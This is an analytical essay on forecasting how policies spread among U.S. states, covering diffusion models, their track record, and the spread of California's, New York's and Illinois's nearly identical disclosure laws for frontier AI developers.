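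They also added the network to five existing event history models, covering lotteries, Indian gaming, the death penalty, restaurant smoking bans and a pool of 151 policies. Four of the models then classified 1 to 3 percentage points more cases correctly, but the smoking-ban model did not improve. Each test predicted one case at a time from all the others, including later ones, so it was easier than a real forecast.

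The more serious problem is that NetInf uses only adoption dates. Desmarais and colleagues simulated adoptions that depended only on states' own traits, and the algorithm still found ties that followed those traits. Two liberal states can therefore appear as leader and follower even if neither influences the other. The ties also describe general patterns across all subjects, so using them for AI means assuming that the states that used to follow California on energy or crime will follow it on AI. Desmarais and colleagues found no sign that different types of policy spread along different routes, which gives the assumption some support, but their data end in 2009.

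The State Policy Innovation and Diffusion database (SPID) has since extended this kind of data to more than 700 policies. For each policy, it lists a one-line description and the year each state adopted it, if it did. It has few policies from the last decade, and it doesn't record repeals or the strength of a law. It would record Colorado's 2024 AI act as a 2024 adoption, even though lawmakers rewrote the act before it took effect.

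### From neighbors to parties

DellaVigna and Kim studied how 602 policies spread among the 48 contiguous states between the 1950s and 2020. They took 549 of the policies from SPID and 53 from economics working papers. For each decade, they fitted an event history model with four kinds of similarity between states: distance, demographics and economy, the Republican share of the presidential vote, and party control of the state government.

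For distance, demographics and the vote, each measure compares the number of adopters among the most similar third of other states with the number expected by chance. If 16 states have adopted a policy, about five would be expected by chance among a state's 15 closest. With five, the measure is 0.01, and with ten it is 0.998. The measure for party control works the same way, but uses states controlled by the same party. Every measure runs from −1 to 1, so the coefficients can be compared directly.

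| Similarity to states that have adopted | Earlier decade | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.36 (1970s) | 0.42 |
| Demographics and economy | 0.23 (1980s) | 0.20 |
| Presidential vote | 0.10 (1970s) | 0.48 |
| Same party in full control | no consistent effect before 2000 | 0.64 |

Distance was the best predictor until 2000, and although its coefficient has barely changed, politics is now a better one. With the 2010s estimates, a state's hazard would rise from 5% to about 9% if unusually many states under the same party had adopted and nothing else differed. The hazard would be about 23% if all four measures were 1 and under 1% if all four were −1.

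DellaVigna and Kim conclude that parties are driving adoption from the top. They tested another explanation, that voters have sorted themselves so that states with the same party in charge now want the same laws, by adding survey measures of voters' policy views and data on migration between states. The coefficient on presidential vote fell from 0.41 to 0.29, but the one on party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. The expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, fits their conclusion. Republican-voting states adopted the Affordable Care Act's expansion later or not at all, although a larger share of their residents would have qualified and the federal government paid nearly the whole cost.

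They also looked at states that moved from divided government to full control by one party. Since 1990, such a switch has raised a state's yearly chance of adopting a policy aligned with that party, relative to one aligned with the other party, by about 2 percentage points. It had no effect on neutral policies, or on any policies before 1990. In states with divided government, adoptions by other divided states don't predict whether a state will adopt a policy. The model's strongest predictor therefore stops applying when a state moves from one-party control to divided government.

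DellaVigna and Kim simulated how a hypothetical policy introduced in California in 2000 would spread to its first ten adopters. With coefficients from the 1990s, the policy spread mainly through the West. With coefficients from the 2010s, it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, and Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it. California's frontier-developer law has so far followed the 2010s pattern, spreading to New York and Illinois, where Democrats also have full control. Three states are too few to confirm this, and the near-unanimous votes in Illinois suggest that the subject isn't yet partisan in the way Medicaid was.

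DellaVigna and Kim also find that policies now reach between 11 and 20 states within ten years more often than they used to, but don't reach more than 20 any more often. A law that spreads quickly among one party's states may stop there. The average yearly hazard has risen from 3% to 5%, but 5% is too high an estimate for a new rule because DellaVigna and Kim dropped policies that ended with fewer than five adopters and, for the rest, counted only the years up to the last adoption. A forecaster can't know whether a rule that three states have adopted will ever reach five.

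### Models of AI adoption

Parinandi and colleagues, whose roll-call results pointed to a growing party divide, also fitted an event history model of AI laws. They used the 181 bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures listed between 2018 and August 2022, 27 of which became law. In their main model, a state adopts when it enacts its first AI law of any kind and then leaves the data. The last column shows how the odds of adoption change when the variable rises by one unit.

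| Variable | Coefficient | Standard error | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bordering state has adopted | 0.86 | 0.94 | 2.4 |
| An ideologically similar state has adopted | −1.95 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| Democrats control the whole government | 2.19 | 1.23 | 8.9 |
| Unemployment, per point | −1.04 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| National inflation, per point | −2.51 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Each later year | 2.94 | 0.60 | 19 |

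Neither kind of neighbor had a statistically significant effect. Unemployment, inflation and the passage of time had significant effects, and the effect of Democratic control was close to significant. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators hesitate to be seen promoting AI when voters are worried about jobs and prices. The results were much the same when they modeled the introduction of bills, except that the effect of Democratic control was no longer close to significant.

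Parinandi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of neighbors' adoptions, but their study could have missed even a large one. It has 15 variables and at most 27 adoptions, fewer than two per variable. The estimated coefficient is 0.86, and within two standard errors of it, a neighbor's adoption could cut a state's odds of adopting by more than half or raise them about fifteenfold. When they let states adopt more than once, the coefficient changed sign, to −0.20.

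The economic results should be read with as much caution. Inflation is a national figure, the same for every state in a given year, and the data run from 2017 to 2022, so the model fits a curve to about six annual values. Any other nationwide change in those years could produce the same coefficient. Unemployment does vary by state, but it peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short. The signs are reversed in some of the study's roll-call models, with legislators more likely to vote yes on AI bills when unemployment and inflation were higher.

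The coefficient on time can't be extrapolated to future years either. It implies that if inflation and everything else stayed the same, a state with a 5% chance of adopting one year would have a 50% chance the next year and a 95% chance the year after.

Mallinson and Jansa show how often such early results change. They took 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted, fitted the same model to each when only a handful of states had acted, and refitted it as more states adopted. The coefficient on neighbors changed substantially until about 20 states had adopted. Statistical significance was even less stable. Only 22 of the 83 policies showed a significant neighbor effect at any stage, and for some of those it appeared and then vanished. For laws against hazing, ideological similarity was significant only when between 16 and 19 states had adopted them. In 2018, Mallinson and a co-author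 found that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states, but the finding disappeared when later adoptions were added. Mallinson and Jansa cite the study by Parinandi and colleagues as an example of research on a policy that is still emerging. They think such work is useful, but only as evidence about early adopters.

Newer studies agree most on geography. *Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026) uses a dyadic model, in which each row is a pair of states in a given year and the outcome is whether one moves its policy toward the other's. It finds that economic capacity and institutional professionalism drive adoption, but geographic proximity does not. Parinandi and colleagues had also found larger economies somewhat more likely to adopt, but they found no effect of legislative professionalism. According to Grossmann in the interview podcast *Making AI policy*, Parinandi's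 later work gives more weight to party alignment and institutional capacity. Kim describes repeated adjustment within each state instead of uniform diffusion.

AI committees may be part of that capacity. *Regulating AI* counts 31 states that have set one up and cites earlier research that found those states more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. A new committee could be a useful early sign of regulation even if it has no influence itself, because a legislature already planning to regulate is more likely to create one.

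### One event or many

Parinandi and colleagues' main model treats every AI law as the same event. A Utah law that pairs universities with companies and an Illinois law limiting how employers use AI in hiring both count as adoptions. Given the share of purely procedural bills that Langehennig and Roney found, a state can easily count as an adopter without regulating anything.

Treating different AI laws as the same event also makes the neighbor variable less precise. When Oregon considers a duty on AI developers, a California law on deepfakes and a California law on developers count equally as a neighbor's adoption. If developer rules spread between neighbors but study commissions don't, combining them would pull the estimated neighbor effect toward zero. The lack of a neighbor effect could be real, or it could result from how the event is defined.

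Jamison and Palacios Figueroa count 38 states that enacted AI laws in 2025 alone. Very few states can be left that have never passed one, so a model of when states pass their first AI law of any kind has almost nothing left to predict.

The alternative is to define the event as the adoption of a single provision, such as a duty to publish a safety framework. Companies and campaigners care about individual provisions, but only a few states have adopted any given provision on frontier developers, which is too few to model. Mallinson and Jansa's estimates began to stabilize at about 20 adoptions.

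Mallinson and Jansa recommend partial pooling as a compromise for studies of many policies at once. The model estimates a separate baseline for each policy but pulls it toward the average across policies, more strongly when a policy has few adoptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that states have adopted a provision twice in 50 state-years, a raw hazard of 4%, while comparable provisions average 2%. If the average carries as much weight as 150 state-years, which would contain three adoptions at that rate, the pooled estimate is (2 + 3) / (50 + 150), or 2.5%. The result depends heavily on which provisions count as comparable, and the database built for this purpose has very little data from the years when states began to regulate AI.

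## How well forecasts of spread have done

Event history models and inferred networks describe how past laws spread, but diffusion studies seldom check whether they can also predict adoptions that the researchers had not yet seen. The test by Desmarais and colleagues comes close, though it used later adoptions to help predict earlier ones.

Connor and Clauset (2018), in *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, set a harder test by asking which state policies become national, in what year, and how many states have to act first. They also published forecasts for two policies that were still spreading in 2018, and those forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

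### Which state policies become national

Connor and Clauset assembled 170 policies that began in the states, some dating from the early nineteenth century. Of these, 81 (48%) later became national through an act of Congress, a federal court ruling or an executive order. Connor and Clauset count all three alike as "national action". They describe each policy with 40 yes-or-no variables covering, for example, its subject, the era in which it began, and whether the first state to adopt it was among the five richest or most liberal.

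They trained two kinds of model on three-quarters of the policies and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 1,000 random splits. Logistic regression was right 57.3% of the time and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, 56.9%. Guessing that no policy would become national was right 52.3% of the time. Logistic regression's gain of five percentage points over that guess amounts to eight or nine policies out of 170. A model that used only the five most informative variables was right 51.8% of the time, slightly less often than the same guess.

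Even the small gain may be overstated. Nine of the 14 health policies that began after 1980 became national through just two acts of Congress. A 1996 law covered four of them, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010 covered five. A random split can put some of the Affordable Care Act's policies in the training data and others in the test data, although a single vote decided them all.

Connor and Clauset propose that researchers assume no feature of a policy predicts its national success until a systematic test shows otherwise. That default is sensible for the 40 variables they tried, but those did not include party control. DellaVigna and Kim found that party control was the strongest predictor in recent decades of which state adopts a policy next, but a model could predict that well and still fail to predict what the federal government will do.

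### The 25-state threshold

For the 81 policies that became national, Connor and Clauset counted how many states had adopted each one by that time. The counts were spread almost evenly from 1 to 49, and nearly as many policies became national with fewer than 13 states or more than 37 as did so in between. The average of 24.8 therefore gives little support to the old rule of thumb that national action follows once half the states or slightly more have adopted a policy.

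Researchers tried to predict each policy's state count from the 40 variables. On unseen policies, every linear model did worse than always predicting the average, about 25, and the random forest did no better. But always predicting 25 would still be wrong by about 12 states on average if the true counts are spread evenly from 1 to 49. Nothing in the data suggests that a policy becomes more likely to go national when the 25th state adopts it.

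### Dating national action

The third model ignores everything about a policy except the dates on which states adopted it. It assumes that adoptions follow a logistic curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens as it approaches 50 states:

P(t) = P₀eʳᵗ / (1 + P₀(eʳᵗ − 1))

- P(t) is the share of states that have the policy t years after the first adoption.
- P₀ is the starting share, usually about 1/50.
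- r is the growth rate. Each year the odds, P/(1 − P), grow by the same factor, eʳ.

To get a range of dates instead of one, Connor and Clauset ran 1,000 simulations for each policy. Each simulation redrew the adoption dates at random from the real ones, shifted each by a random amount (typically about a year), and fitted a curve. It then picked one of the 81 historical thresholds at random and recorded the year the curve crossed it.

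The method was tested on two policies whose outcomes were already known. Same-sex marriage became legal in Massachusetts in 2004 and nationwide with a Supreme Court ruling in 2015. Controls on the medicines used to make methamphetamine began in Oklahoma in 1996, and Congress passed a national law in March 2006. The table shows how much probability the forecasts gave to the true year and the years around it.

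| Policy and data used | True year | Within two years of it | Ten or more years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage, first 5 states | about 8% | 38.7% | 18.4% |
| Same-sex marriage, first 10 states | about 10% | 43.6% | 17.5% |
| Methamphetamine controls, first 5 states | 7.6% | 38.8% | 17.7% |
| Methamphetamine controls, first 10 states | 7.0% | 26.3% | 32.2% |

Spreading the probability evenly over 25 years would put 20% on any five-year window, and the model did about twice as well as that in three of the four cases. More data made the methamphetamine forecast worse, because the sixth to tenth states acted slowly and then 15 states acted in the second half of 2005, a burst that a smooth curve could not predict.

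Both test cases had already become national, so they don't test the model's assumption that national action will eventually come. The model's thresholds all come from policies that became national, and every curve eventually reaches 50 states, so it can't forecast that national action will never come, though it can get the year wrong.

### Marijuana and "stand your ground" laws

The two real forecasts date from 2018. One was about legal recreational marijuana, which nine states had by July of that year. The other was about "stand your ground" laws, which remove the duty to retreat before using force in self-defense. Connor and Clauset counted 25 states with such laws.

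| | Recreational marijuana | "Stand your ground" |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely year of national action | 2023 (10.5%) | 2018 (11.0%) |
| Median year | 2023 | 2023 |
| Chance of national action by the end of 2022 | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Chance that it would take about ten years or more | 28.2% | 30.9% |
| States with the law, latest count | 24 | 30 |
| National action by December 2026 | None | None |

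Neither policy has become national. For marijuana, the closest step to a national policy is an order that the Justice Department issued in April 2026. According to the Rockefeller Institute's *The Realities of Rescheduling Medical Cannabis*, the order moved approved medicines and state-regulated medical products into a less restrictive federal category, but it left out recreational programs and did not legalize the drug. In November, the Drug Enforcement Administration was still filing its final brief in a hearing on rescheduling, Angell (2026) reports in *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing*.

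Two misses don't refute a probability forecast. The marijuana model put the chance of national action by now at 50% to 72%, leaving a 28% to 50% chance of none. The 50% is too high, though, because it assumes that marijuana legalization will eventually become national, and only 48% of the policies in the data did. Allowing for that lowers the chance of national action by the end of 2023 to about 24%.

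The forecast of how many states would legalize recreational marijuana did well for five years and then failed. A logistic curve drawn through two states in 2012 (Colorado and Washington) and nine in 2018 reaches 23 states in 2023 and 33 in 2026. The actual number was 24 in 2023, after Ohio's voters approved legalization that November, and *Where is marijuana legal?* (Castro, 2026) still lists 24 as of 10 November 2026. The curve always ends at 50 states, so it cannot represent a policy that stops spreading halfway.

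Mallinson and Jansa describe the cure model, which takes its name from medicine and estimates the chance that a state will never adopt. They warn that a state the model labels as "cured" may adopt later if its politics change. Pennsylvania could soon be an example. Castro reports that a Republican Senate was the main obstacle to legalization there. Democrats won control of the Senate in November 2026 and will hold the whole state government in 2027. DellaVigna and Kim's party measures would capture that change, but a curve fitted to adoption dates would not.

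The "stand your ground" forecast included thresholds that the policy had already passed, a flaw that was visible at the time. With 25 states on the list, the policy had passed about half of the historical thresholds, so many simulations predicted national action in 2018, the year of the forecast. But a policy that has reached 25 states without becoming national can't have a threshold of 10. Dropping the thresholds already passed would have moved the forecast later.

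That forecast also depends on what counts as a stand-your-ground law. Connor and Clauset date the first one to 1994 and the second to 2005, and because of that long gap, some of their five-state simulations put national action in the 2050s. Northeastern University's *What are stand your ground laws* starts the list with Florida in 2005, which would give a much steeper curve. Giffords Law Center (2021), which campaigns against the laws, counted 30 states with a statute and eight more where courts had imposed the same standard.

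### Policies that never spread

Forecasting how far a new law will spread requires data on laws that didn't spread, but most diffusion datasets contain few of them because of selection bias. Mallinson and Jansa's 83 policies all reached at least 42 states. Connor and Clauset took most of their policies from lists that other diffusion researchers had compiled, so even the 48% rate of national action is probably too high for a state law passed this year.

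Jordan (2019), in *What Happens in Your State Doesn't Stay in Your State*, measured how widely ballot measures spread. These are proposals that a state's voters decide directly. Jordan collected nearly 7,800 of them from 1902 to 2016, drew a random sample of 50 and looked for similar measures in other states. Nearly half never appeared in a second state, almost three-quarters appeared in fewer than a handful of states, and three (6%) reached 15 or more.

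Jordan then fitted an event history model to the sample. On average, a state had a 0.3% chance of adopting a given measure in a given year. Each additional state that had already pursued the measure raised that chance by 0.1 percentage points, which Jordan treats as the effect of learning from other states. Leaving out measures that only one state pursued made no significant difference. When the model included only measures that six or more states had pursued, the increase doubled to 0.2 points.

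This doubling is weaker evidence about learning than it seems. The coefficients for learning in Jordan's two models were not statistically different, and because fewer than a handful of states adopted almost three-quarters of the measures in the sample, the second model can have used only about a dozen measures. The increase in percentage points also depends on the starting chance. If each earlier adopter raises a state's chance of adoption by a third, a chance of 0.3% rises by 0.1 points and a chance of 0.6% by 0.2 points, although the influence is equally strong in both cases. Widely adopted measures have a higher starting chance almost by definition. The forecasting error is much the same whether the doubling reflects stronger learning or a higher starting chance, since a model fitted to successful policies will give a new one too high a probability.

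The direction of the bias can differ between variables and between studies. Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues (2016) studied interstate compacts, which are formal agreements between states, including some that few states joined. They found that focusing on successful policies leads researchers to overestimate the influence of neighboring states but underestimate the influence of the number of earlier adopters. Jordan found the opposite for earlier adopters. A forecaster therefore can't correct a published coefficient just by cutting it in half.

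### Models that combine many policies

Researchers often respond to the shortage of adoptions by combining many policies in one model, called a pooled event history analysis. Kreitzer and Boehmke's *Modeling Heterogeneity in Pooled Event History Analysis* (2021) points out that this assumes a variable has the same effect on every policy, which is often untrue.

*Everybody Out of the Pool!*, an April 2026 conference paper, appears from its title to address this problem. It uses machine learning to test how well diffusion models predict, a test the field has mostly skipped. Its public summary reports strengths and weaknesses in current approaches but gives no accuracy figures. Until those are available, the most detailed published test is Connor and Clauset's study, which covers national action rather than which state will adopt next.

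### Two technology laws after their third adoption

Two kinds of law on personal data show how little the first few adoption dates help in predicting how a law will spread. A breach-notification law requires an organization to tell people when someone has gained unauthorized access to their data. A comprehensive consumer privacy law gives people rights over the data that companies hold about them, such as the right to see or delete it. California passed the first breach-notification law in 2002 and the first comprehensive privacy law in 2018.

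In both cases, no other state followed for more than two years, and then two did in the third year. A forecaster who looked only at dates would have had the same data for both laws at that point, and so would have made the same forecast for each. The table's last column gives the values of a logistic curve through one state at the start and three in the third year. The other columns give the total number of states at the end of each year.

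| Years after California | Breach notification | Consumer privacy | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (2002) | 1 (2018) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | about 23 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | about 35 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | about 39 | 12 | 6 |
| 6 | 44 | 19 | 8 |
| 7 | 45 (2009) | 19 (2025) | 11 |

Published lists differ by a state or two. Some early breach laws covered only government agencies, and the privacy column leaves out a 2023 Florida law that applies mainly to very large companies. By 2018, when Alabama and South Dakota passed theirs, all 50 states had breach notification laws. Congress had still not passed a general one, so the 25-state threshold failed here too.

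An event history model would not have helped in time. Mallinson and Jansa didn't attempt estimates before the fifth calendar year in which a policy gained adopters, because earlier estimates varied wildly or could not be computed. For breach notification, the fifth such year was 2008, when 44 states already had a law. For privacy, it was 2024, and no state adopted a law the next year.

Information outside the adoption dates would have been more useful. In February 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records, disclosed that criminals had obtained some of them. At first it notified only Californians, as California's law required. Legislators elsewhere had an obvious reason to seek the same protection for their own residents, and about 22 states passed notification laws that year. A forecaster in the spring of 2005 could have recognized the disclosure as a nationwide shock and raised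 the estimate well above the curve. Privacy laws had no comparable event behind them in 2021, and they required much more of companies, so it was reasonable to expect them to spread more slowly.

The texts of the early state privacy laws contained a clue about their spread that was missing from the adoption dates. Virginia and Colorado, the second and third states to pass such laws, structured theirs differently from California's. Both divide companies into controllers, which decide how to use personal data, and processors, which handle it on a controller's behalf. Both drew on a bill that Washington State's legislature had debated since 2019 and never passed. Most later states followed this structure, so Virginia's version has spread further than California's. By July 2021, a forecaster who compared the three texts could have seen that California's was the one that differed. A database of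 adoption years would list California first and omit Washington's bill.

These two laws are also a biased sample, because people remember them for having spread. Illinois passed the first biometric privacy law, which restricts the collection of fingerprints and face scans, in 2008. Texas followed in 2009 and Washington in 2017, but no other state had passed a separate law of this kind for private companies by the end of 2021.

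Jordan's sample gives a rough base rate because it includes ballot measures that failed to spread. Just over half of the measures reached a second state and 6% reached 15, so a measure that had reached two states had about a 12% chance of reaching 15. For measures that had reached a handful of states, the chance was about 23%. After a bill's third adoption, a forecaster might therefore have started with an estimate between 12% and 23%, although ballot measures are an imperfect guide to bills.

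Four years after the third state adopted each kind of law, 45 states had a breach-notification law, 19 had a consumer privacy law and 3 had a biometric privacy law. Frontier-developer laws reached their third state in July 2026, less than a year after the first, which is faster than any of those three kinds of law. On these precedents alone, a forecast of how many states will have a frontier-developer law in 2030 would have to cover almost the whole range from 3 to 45.

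## Disclosure rules for developers of the largest models

California, New York and Illinois have almost the same law on frontier developers. Their governors signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. These laws are the clearest case so far of an AI safety rule spreading between states, and the public record is detailed enough to check what each forecasting method would have shown before each signature.

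### How the three laws came about

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 dates from January 2025, but the Assembly added the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act to it only on 5 September, according to the Senate floor analysis in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. The analysis lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after the tech industry lobbied them. Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

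New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 reached its final wording. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act, and it was unclear whether she would veto the bill until she signed it on 19 December, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She had first negotiated a rewrite with lawmakers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that the rewrite was introduced on 6 January 2026, won final passage on 11 March and was signed by Hochul on 27 March. It repealed the 2025 text and replaced it with much of California's.

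New York's legislature voted to regulate three months before California's did, but California adopted its law first, in September 2025, and New York adopted its own in December. A database of adoption dates would therefore show the two legislatures' decisions in the wrong order. New York did follow California in the wording of its law, and perhaps in the governor's decision to sign it.

### What each state copied, changed and added

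The table compares the laws as they now stand.

| Provision | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $500 million in revenue the year before | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework (large developers) | Ten topics, from 2026 | Same ten, from 2027 | Same ten, from 2028 |
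| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report if lives are in imminent danger | Within 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Same as New York |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |

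All three laws concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Large frontier developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks, and must follow what they publish.

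The copying is clear in the opening sentence of the definition of catastrophic risk, where the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share 61 words in order. California's version has three extra words because it spells out "one billion dollars" before giving the figure. With 3 points for each matching word and 3 off for each extra word, that sentence alone scores 174. Only about 0.6% of the pairs in Linder and colleagues' study scored above 100.

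A drafting mistake in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* suggests that New York copied California rather than the reverse, which a similarity score can't show. California's law puts the duty to send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use in its section on transparency. New York's drafters moved that duty to the section on reporting, but their clause keeping the summaries confidential still refers to the transparency section. In this case the dates already show who copied whom, but the same check could help where they don't, as with the bills that matched Workday's template before it was public.

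New York shortened the incident deadline, added registration and raised the penalty for repeat violations. It also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules and enforce the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York left out California's whistleblower rules.

Illinois legislators generally chose the stricter version where the New York and California laws differed, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). They took the 72-hour deadline and the $3 million penalty from New York and the whistleblower rules from California. An exception is the start date for the safety framework, which is a year later than New York's and two years later than California's.

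The main addition in Illinois is a yearly independent audit. Starting in January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, a company must hire an independent third party each year to check its compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, while the public gets a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of the company receiving it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with the California and New York laws, which only require a company to describe how it uses third parties.

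All three laws let a company meet some or all of its state duties by following an equivalent federal standard. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois accepts such a standard only if it requires audits at least as strict as the state's own.

Comparisons of these laws can go wrong by using repealed text. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, July 2026), an alert from the law firm Skadden, lists New York's threshold for catastrophic risk as 100 people and its minimum for computing costs as $100 million. Both figures come from the 2025 text, which New York had repealed in March. A program that compared Illinois's law with that text would understate how much the two states' laws have in common.

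### Votes, and the wish for one standard

The California Senate passed SB 53 by 29–8 in the bill's final vote on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Both sponsors were Democrats. Republicans held 10 of the 40 seats, so if all eight no votes were theirs, at most two Republicans voted yes. The bill had slightly wider support in the Assembly, where the Republicans Dixon and Sanchez are among the 59 yes votes that FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists by name.

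The Illinois votes were much less partisan. Democrats held 40 of the 59 Senate seats, so the 52–5 vote means that at least 12 of the 19 Republicans voted yes. The House vote was 110–0. LegiScan labels the bill "Broadly Bipartisan", and 11 of its 91 sponsors are Republicans. Only one of the 11, Senator Sue Rezin, had signed on before the Senate voted, so the final sponsor list can't be used to test a forecast of that vote. The Republican leaders of both chambers signed on on 27 May, the day of the House vote.

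Several supporters of these laws wanted other governments to adopt similar ones. Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor JB Pritzker said at the Illinois signing that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the shared framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

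Developers had good reasons to accept such a standard. According to the findings at the start of SB 53, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law mostly made an existing practice compulsory. Latham & Watkins expects existing compliance programs to need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit.

Support also came from outside the Democratic Party. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) presents SB 315 as modeled on the California and New York laws. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

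### Similar bills that have not passed

MultiState tracks thousands of AI-related bills but counts only a handful each session that deal with catastrophic risk from AI. In July 2025, before any governor had signed such a bill, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) named SB 53, the RAISE Act and a Michigan bill introduced by a Republican as the three most significant. A later list in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds bills in Illinois and Massachusetts.

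| Bill | Party control of the state in 2026 | Outcome by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Democratic | Not law |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Divided | Not law |
| Illinois SB 3312 | Democratic | Stalled, but its sponsor moved the subject to SB 315 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act | Democratic | Not law |

Bailey's October report still counted only three states with such laws. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) had noted a year earlier that some states were considering similar bills, so these lists may leave out other failed bills.

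The Carnegie list is the fairest basis for a success rate because it predates the governors' decisions. A list drawn up after Illinois acted would tend to include successes and overlook forgotten bills. Two of the three bills on the Carnegie list became law by the end of 2025, far above the rate of about 12% for state AI bills in general. But three bills are a tiny sample, and one of them had already passed both chambers.

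### What the methods would have shown

Comparing the wording of bills would not have shown in advance that New York would adopt California's text. In July 2025, Carnegie described SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Michigan bill as all requiring "Safety and Security Protocols". California's September amendments used the term "frontier AI framework" instead, while New York's text had been settled since June, so a program that tracked wording would probably have shown the two bills growing less alike that autumn. New York's near-copy of the California law appeared on 6 January 2026, 18 days after Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It gave companies about nine weeks' notice of the final requirements before lawmakers finished passing them.

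The wording would have been more useful for Illinois. The ILCompute consortium in SB 3312 resembles CalCompute in California's law, and New York's law has no equivalent, which suggests that the drafters worked from California's text. A forecaster could have identified Illinois as a likely adopter in February 2026, three months before its legislature voted, but would have flagged SB 3312 rather than the shell bill that became law.

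Vote models could not have helped much with New York after June 2025, since only the governor's decision remained. For the other two states, the party averages from Parinandi and colleagues' study of consumer-protection bills provide a simple test. The estimated chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for Democrats and 84% for Republicans.

| Chamber | Forecast yes votes | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|
| California Senate, 40 members | 38 | 29–8 |
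| Illinois Senate, 59 members | 56 | 52–5 |

The forecast is close for Illinois and much too high for California. If the forecaster had learned from the California vote and assumed that only one Republican in five would vote yes, the forecast for Illinois would have been 44 yes votes, which is too low. The bill passes under every version of the forecast, and would have passed even if every Republican had voted no. Any bill that Democratic leaders brought to the floor in these states was likely to pass, so the uncertainty was whether they would bring it.

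A late sign of that came in Illinois. On 7 May, four days before the AI text appeared, the Senate's Assignments committee revived SB 315 after more than a year. Someone watching the shell bill would have known that the leaders planned to use it, but not for what.

Diffusion models would have identified the right group of states. When the 2026 sessions began, Democrats fully controlled 14 states besides California and New York. DellaVigna and Kim's estimates imply that an average state has a 9% chance of adopting a law in a given year once many states under the same party have adopted it. If each of the 14 states had that chance, the expected number of adoptions would be 1.3, and the chance of at least one would be 73%. One state, Illinois, did adopt. But the model gives Illinois the same chance as Oregon or Delaware, and 9% is probably too high for a law that only two states had.

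The models work better in combination. Party control narrows the candidates to 14 states, and a search for live bills on the subject narrows them further. Of the bills on the CSIS list, only those in Illinois and Massachusetts came from these states, and one of the two became law. A company with this short list in February 2026 would have had good reason to follow the Illinois legislature, but no good basis for a precise probability of passage.

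### The audit duty

None of the three methods would have forecast the audit duty. Text similarity would have suggested a law without one, because both laws that Illinois was copying lacked it. A vote model predicts votes only on provisions that someone has already proposed. A diffusion model predicts that states will follow earlier adopters, and no state had yet adopted an audit duty.

According to MultiState, advocates had sought audits in connection with both earlier laws, in California and New York, and lost. A forecaster who used those two states as the reference class would have set the odds of an audit requirement low.

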